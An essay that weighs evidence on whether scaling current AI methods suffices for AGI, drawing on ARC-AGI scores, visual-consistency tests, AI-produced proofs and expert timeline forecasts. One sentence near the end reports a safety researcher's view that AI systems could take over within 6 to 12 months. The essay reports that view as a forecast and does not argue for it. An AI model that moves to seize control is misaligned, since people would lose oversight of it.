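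This is a form of continual learning in which robots act, people collect and label the results, and the next model learns from them. If a robot drops a glass, only the next model can learn from the mistake. The cycle uses only prediction and reward, so it fits the weak version of the scale claim.

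## Tests of abilities that scale may not supply

Researchers have designed several tests around abilities they did not expect scaling to bring, and AI systems have now passed the best-known series, ARC-AGI. This makes it more likely that AGI needs no new architecture or learning method. But much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software around the model, so the results only weakly support the idea that pretraining alone is enough. Models still misread simple pictures, and they do best at work that a computer can check.

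### What an ARC puzzle asks

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells on a side. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to delete every shape except the largest and colour that one red. A solver needs only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and the difference between inside and outside. Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help.

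*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a report from the organisation that runs the tests, says Chollet and his colleagues expected scaled models to fail. They thought a model with only pretraining could memorise patterns and interpolate between them, but couldn't handle a task unlike any it had seen, even an easy one. The early scores fit that view. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% four years later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

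The foundation has released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules in one puzzle, and a puzzle takes people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and how to win. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people.

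### How the scores rose

| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% | Within a $10,000 limit |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 87.5% | 172 times the compute |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% | $0.20 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 with added software | 75% | Under $8 per puzzle, public set |
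| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Best competition entry | 91% | Offline |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | Standard set-up |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard set-up |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard set-up, $26,000 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | OpenAI's memory settings, $19,000 |

The jump on ARC-AGI-1 is the easiest to explain. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss after pretraining, so the rise from 5% to 75.7% must have come almost entirely from later training and longer reasoning. OpenAI had also trained o3 on ARC's public practice puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* report attributes the jump to reasoning at the time of use, and notes that base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

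On ARC-AGI-2, software around the model made a large difference. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a best competition score of 24%. About seven weeks after that contest ended, the startup Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles using GPT-5.2 and its own code for organising the model's reasoning, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The two scores come from different sets of puzzles, and Poetiq spent up to 40 times as much per puzzle. In the latest contest, four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles, and the winner, Fields Model, scored 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

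*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the strong entries. It uses an open model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder compressed to run on four modest chips. Several copies of the model each write a program for the hidden rule and test it on the examples, and another copy revises their answers. The system scored 87% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the score to many choices in design, training and use rather than to any single component.

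Practice may explain part of the rise. Because a computer can check ARC answers, a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation thinks this has happened, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's colour code, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or its colours. With enough practice of this kind, ARC would no longer test how a model handles unfamiliar problems.

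That explanation works less well for ARC-AGI-3. Its designers required every game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set, and models' scores still rose from under 1% to nearly 100% within the year.

### What a failed test can mean

A low score has at least three possible explanations. The model may lack something that no amount of scale will supply, it may need more scale or training, or the test conditions may prevent it from using an ability it already has. The score alone doesn't show which explanation applies.

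GPT-5.6 Sol shows how easily people can choose the wrong explanation for a low score. In July 2026 OpenAI's model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it had recently solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem that had been open for decades. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the score "scandalous". But the standard test software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The software kept only the model's moves and brief notes, and it dropped the oldest of those once the record grew too long.

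OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* records that, also in July, a system called Tycho scored 100% on the public games by having a general model write a working simulation of each game and plan with it.

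Newer models also did much better under the old conditions, so better memory settings account for only part of the improvement. With the standard software, GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high as Sol. With OpenAI's settings, it scored 96.7% even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none", so long deliberation before each move wasn't essential. These results don't show how much of Astra's advantage came from pretraining and how much from RL.

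ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defends the standard software, arguing that a future AGI should be able to choose for itself what to write down. That demand is reasonable, and models still fall short of it. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard software at 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% with that software and 100% with its provider's settings. But the provider's settings give the fairer comparison with people, because the people in ARC's tests remembered their earlier thoughts.

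A score that stays low while compute grows by several orders of magnitude is better evidence of a missing principle than a single low score. Before reasoning models, ARC-AGI-1 results nearly fit this pattern. Training compute grew roughly 70-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet even the later GPT-4o scored only 5%. In mid-2024 it was reasonable to conclude from these results that pretraining would never solve the puzzles, and that may have been correct. But it would have been a mistake to conclude that AGI needs a new principle, because RL for reasoning, which did solve them, is a form of learning from reward.

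Some results also offer support to critics who favour symbolic methods. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a system that uses no neural network and instead searches for short programs matching the examples. It solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural network that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.5%, more than either alone. Frieder's agents also run explicit programs, but a language model writes them, which fits de Freitas's view that large networks can create and manipulate symbols themselves.

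### Learning from few examples

People can often learn a game in minutes, and critics have long argued that neural networks need far too much data. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves to measure how efficiently a player learns. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of moves among those who finished each level. Before launch, its staff expected people to keep needing fewer moves than AI, even if AI could solve the games. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

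ARC Prize reviewed 160 attempts by two earlier models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that they often failed because they formed a false idea of the game as a whole, even when they saw correctly what a move did (*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). Astra kept compact notes on objects, rules and planned moves, in a shorthand it made up for each game, and generally played efficiently once it understood the rules.

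This is good evidence that a trained model can learn a small, orderly world from little experience. But Astra had already learned from an enormous amount of training data, so the result doesn't show that it needed little experience overall. People also come to the games with years of experience, but they have read far less. So Ord's observation that people become intelligent without reading the whole internet still holds.

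Small transformers trained only on puzzles can learn some abstract rules from little data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained one from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles in an hour and a half on a single consumer graphics card. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1, nearly nine times GPT-4o's score, though on a different set of puzzles. It scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. In the 2026 contest, a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, reached 36% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. However, these models can do nothing except ARC puzzles.

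If a model can learn almost any new task quickly after one enormous round of training, its inefficient use of data mainly makes that training expensive. The inefficiency becomes a barrier to reaching AGI by scale alone in fields where little data exists and the model's general knowledge doesn't help. Astra's quick learning also doesn't solve the problem of learning after deployment, because what it works out about a game is not stored in its weights.

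### Easy questions that models still get wrong

For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The team kept only questions that at least one of several existing models had got wrong, so the scores don't represent how models perform in everyday use.

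On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The team also asked every question six times and calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 right answers out of 16. The five models averaged 86% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%.

Small error rates compound quickly under such a rule. A model with Astra's average accuracy of 97.8% would get all 16 questions right only 70% of the time if its errors were independent. Astra does much better because its result on a given question rarely changes between tries. It answers 97.5% of questions correctly on all four tries and fails about 2% on all four.

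Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability being tested, because they solve nearly every group of questions at least once. But solving a group once takes only one right answer in 16 tries at four different questions. A model that can count the mugs in one picture may still be unable to count them in another where some are partly hidden. Nearly all of Astra's remaining errors look like missing skill on particular questions. Across all the models, only about half of the shortfall came from questions they always failed, and the rest came from inconsistency.

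Errors of visual perception account for 73% of wrong answers, especially misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Longer reasoning hardly helps with these. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its consistency score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. This makes sense if the model never extracted the visual detail it needs, since more reasoning doesn't supply that detail.

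*Humanity's First Exam* is therefore evidence against the view that more compute at the time of use will fix everything. It is much weaker evidence that vision needs a new principle, because new models are improving fast. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31% for consistency on the visual questions, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 62%. GPT-6 Astra scored 74%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90%. The scores don't show whether more visual data, larger models or better training caused the improvement. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions chosen because people find them easy, also found consistent weaknesses, so the problem isn't limited to one set of questions.

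Human testers also made mistakes. Individually, they answered 91% of the original questions (one per group) correctly, which is below the best models' average. They were worst at logic and calculation and best at pictures, while models showed the reverse pattern. The testers did not answer four variants four times each, so it is unknown whether people would beat the models' 86% for consistency.

### Thousands of attempts and a proof checker

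Mathematics was expected to be hard for systems that learn by predicting text, because one wrong step invalidates a proof. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider about AGI* (May 2022), Marcus predicted that even in 2029, AI would not be able to convert arbitrary proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form a computer can check.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, with a computer-checked proof. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Kelly and colleagues cite a version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable mathematics.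 These results make Marcus's prediction very unlikely to hold until 2029, though they don't prove that AI can translate every proof in the literature.

Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the Navier–Stokes solution in 88 hours, which is about 100 years of continuous work if all of them worked throughout. A proof checker makes effort on this scale worthwhile because it tests every logical step and rejects proofs with gaps. Suppose one agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a correct proof. If the attempts are independent, 10,000 agents have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one, and the checker can pick it out without a person reading the failures. Real agents share their work, so this is a simplification, but it shows why a system can solve a famous problem and still be unreliable on easy ones. One correct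 proof among thousands of attempts is enough to solve a mathematical problem, whereas the consistency score in *Humanity's First Exam* allows no failures.

The results combine several kinds of scale. Pachocki links OpenAI's series of mathematical solutions to lower pretraining loss, but the models also went through a lot of RL, and 10,000 agents used a great deal of compute while they worked. None of this requires a new principle in the sense used here.

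The agents may not have supplied every important idea. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the proof is still strong evidence that AI can complete a difficult argument, but weaker evidence that it can find the right approach on its own.

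### Work that no program can check

The *ARC-AGI-3* report says that today's reasoning models can automate a field only if the base model knows enough about the subject and there is an exact way to tell whether an answer is right. The foundation finds the need for prior knowledge strange, because people can reason about subjects they know little about. It concludes that models fall short of AGI partly because they depend on people to gather the knowledge and build the checks.

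That was in spring 2026, before Astra learned ARC's unfamiliar games without being told how to win. This result weakens the argument about knowledge, but it provides little evidence about work without exact answers. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations.

Research at the AI companies shows a similar limit. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September its agents could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided which systems to scale up. This may be partly because the company wants to keep people in control, but METR's staff also found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful.

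The gap might exist because judgement needs something that prediction and reward can't produce, in which case more scale won't close it. Or models might lack judgement because developers have no good way to reward it, in which case models would acquire it if graders improved or if skills from mathematics and programming carried over. Both explanations fit the record so far, which is fast progress where a computer can check the answer and slower progress elsewhere, but they predict different results as models grow. If models keep improving at open-ended work without a dedicated grader, even slowly, the gap is probably a matter of training and scale.

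According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can create new ideas as well as apply known ones. Grading it will be difficult. If a program can identify good inventions, developers can use a similar program to train their models, as they probably did with ARC's earlier puzzles. Otherwise, people will have to grade the test, which will be slow and expensive, and they may disagree about whether an idea is new.

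## What researchers and forecasters expect

In a 2025 survey, about three quarters of AI researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. By late 2026, several well-known forecasters expected AI to overtake top human experts within a few years. Both groups could be right, because many of these forecasts assume that AI will soon take over AI research and invent better methods. Expert opinion is fairly weak evidence either way, since most experts have underestimated the pace of progress.

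### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published the best-known survey on this question in March 2025. In it, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked in academia and 19% in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

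The survey's wording covers all current approaches, not just language models. This makes the result stronger in one way, because someone who expected a mixture of existing methods to reach AGI had no reason to answer "unlikely". But the wording doesn't specify whether ordinary engineering counts as scaling up, so a researcher who expected AGI from transformers with longer memory and better RL could reasonably have given either answer. The survey is therefore good evidence that researchers rejected the strong version of the scale claim, but it doesn't show how many rejected the weak version.

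The survey accompanied a study that 24 researchers conducted from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when reasoning models were still new. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses the researchers saw in AI systems at the time, including poor long-term planning, no continual learning and no structured memory of past events. Models have since become much better at planning, at least in ARC's games, but they still don't learn after release.

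Respondents' interests may also have affected their answers. Few academics can afford a frontier training run, so they have some reason to hope that ideas will matter more than chips. Company researchers have the opposite incentive, and the 76% combines both groups.

In November 2026 a panel of 12 experts convened by Stanford University concluded that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is now meeting limits on data and compute (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). The panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to matter more from now on (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). This expectation is mostly a judgement about cost, and longer reasoning also uses more compute. The panel's view is compatible with Epoch AI's projections, which leave room for the largest training runs to keep growing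 quickly until about 2029.

### Surveys about dates

Other large surveys have asked when AI will reach a milestone, which bears only indirectly on whether scale is enough. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. It gave a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording.

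The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI more precisely in the spring 2026 round of its regular expert panel survey, as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

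The same experts expected models to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. The median expert also gave even odds that models would reach eight hours by 2030. If the 80% time horizon doubles every four months, as METR's 50% time horizon recently has, it would go from three hours to eight in less than six months.

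Experts who underestimate AI progress over the next few months may also be underestimating it over the next few decades. This doesn't prove that a forecast of 2050 for AGI is too late, because AGI may require much more than the ability to complete long software tasks.

### What leading researchers say

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was once among the strongest believers in scale. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an age of scaling had lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that the field was returning to an "age of research", now with much bigger computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, mainly because models generalise much worse than people. He expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. He has a financial interest in this view, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has far less compute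 than OpenAI and would benefit if new ideas mattered more.

Supporters of scale often cite Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, but Sutton doesn't think language models are the right thing to scale. He told Patel in September 2025 that they imitate what people say, have no real goal and don't learn from the consequences of their actions. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, as he and Silver had argued that spring. His criticism applies less to models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, though these also stop learning after release.

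Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, takes a position between the two sides. In December 2025 he said developers must push scaling "to the maximum", because it would be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it, but he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed. Earlier that year he had expected AGI in five to ten years. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he shortened this to two to three years in 2026. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he proposes is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

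Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes closest to defending the scale claim. In an interview with Patel in February 2026, he said he still believed what he had written in 2017, that clever techniques matter less than a few basic ingredients, including compute, plenty of good and varied data, long training and an objective that keeps working at larger scale. These ingredients apply to RL as well as pretraining, so his view is a form of the weak version of the claim.

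Hassabis and Amodei both run organisations that spend billions of dollars on chips, and a belief that AGI is near helps justify the spending. But some people in the industry have called for measures that could cost their employers money. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The employees asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing development. A warning can also advertise how powerful a product is, but asking for help to slow down is not ordinary marketing. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, whose companies published the loss curves.

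### Why some forecasts moved to 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development. The group's director, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has changed his forecasts a lot. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would arrive before 2029.

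Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected this milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define it as AI so good at research that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

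The forecasters' main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026) reports that Anthropic's capability index rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The forecasters estimated that AI's help alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly the result if AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the earlier rate. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026. The forecasters then extrapolated the new data in several ways.

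| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the level of automation in Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

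The agreement between these methods is less impressive than it looks, because most of them rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's data. An overall speed-up by a factor of only 1.3 would not have surprised METR. If AI caused 80% of that speed-up, its contribution would be 1.24 instead of 1.7. Tadepalli argues that AI deserves less than half of the credit, which would put its contribution below 1.45 even if progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9. The February 2027 date comes from the few runs of a model that had given such a speed-up a very low probability. The forecasters looked for what was wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

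Their previous method, which used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute automated coding would require, had problems too. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon would be long enough for automated coding, or whether any would be.

Others have shortened their forecasts too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In 2025, Patel argued that models' inability to learn on the job would hold them back for years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks progress could become fast enough for AI systems to take over within 6 to 12 months.

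Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has changed his forecast much less. For more than a decade he has given roughly even odds of AGI by 2028, and he repeated that estimate in December 2025. In November 2026 he provisionally raised it to 65% for "Minimal AGI", as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. His standard is lower than the AI Futures Project's, because minimal AGI only has to do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, not beat the best experts.

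### Short timelines without the scale claim

Someone can expect AGI in 2028 and still reject the claim that scale is enough to reach it. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI systems that can do AI research will come first and speed up the work that leads to AI better than top experts. Those systems might develop a replacement for the transformer during that work. The evidence that changed the group's mind also wasn't about training compute, since METR had concluded that faster growth in compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up.

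A forecaster could believe that today's methods will reach AGI with 100,000 times more compute but still expect limits on chips and money to delay it for decades. A forecast supports the scale claim only if the forecaster expects current methods to be enough, and most published forecasts don't include that information.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will take much longer to change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Their view is compatible with the claim that scale is enough to reach AGI, because that claim is about what AI can do, not how quickly it changes the economy.

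Kapoor and colleagues disagree more directly with the AI Futures Project about automated research. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. If this gap lasts, AI could make experiments much faster without finding the new ideas that an automated route to AGI might need. The early results don't show how long the gap will last, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

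### How past predictions turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) grades his own forecasts and other people's, and reports that forecasters since early 2025 have more often been too cautious than too bold. Todd also wrote the 80,000 Hours article on AGI by 2030.

| Forecast | Date of forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 (median of over 1,000 researchers) | December 2024 | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, September 2026 |
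| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 (Todd) | August 2025 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | August 2025 | 53% by the end of 2025 |

A later panel's forecasts for mathematics were better but still underestimated the pace of progress. In November 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

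Todd thinks his forecasts were too slow partly because he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged low scores. In log-odds, the scale behind the ECI, going from 2% to 4% is nearly as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees only a two-point gain can easily miss how fast a model is improving.

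Extrapolating trends has worked better than expecting sudden jumps. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing good arguments that much larger training runs and more RL might bring a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. The time horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, faster than the historical 210 days. But Greenblatt noted that the bigger runs had not produced any very large jumps.

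*AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75%. Some company leaders' predictions were less accurate. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled predictions, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that it would soon write 90% of code. The site chooses the most publicized predictions, so this isn't a fair sample. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

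Sceptics have often been wrong about specific limits. In January 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, models trained only on text could answer such questions. In March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out, Marcus wrote that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns. In 2025 he dismissed as "pure fantasy" former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's forecast of rapid progress in mathematics. Sutskever said in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet. He gave no date, but OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than it had in years.

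Some cautious predictions have held up better. Chollet was right that pretraining alone would do badly on ARC's puzzles. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on total output or employment by 2026. In early 2024, Marcus predicted several models about as good as GPT-4 that year but no huge advance. This was roughly true until OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September.
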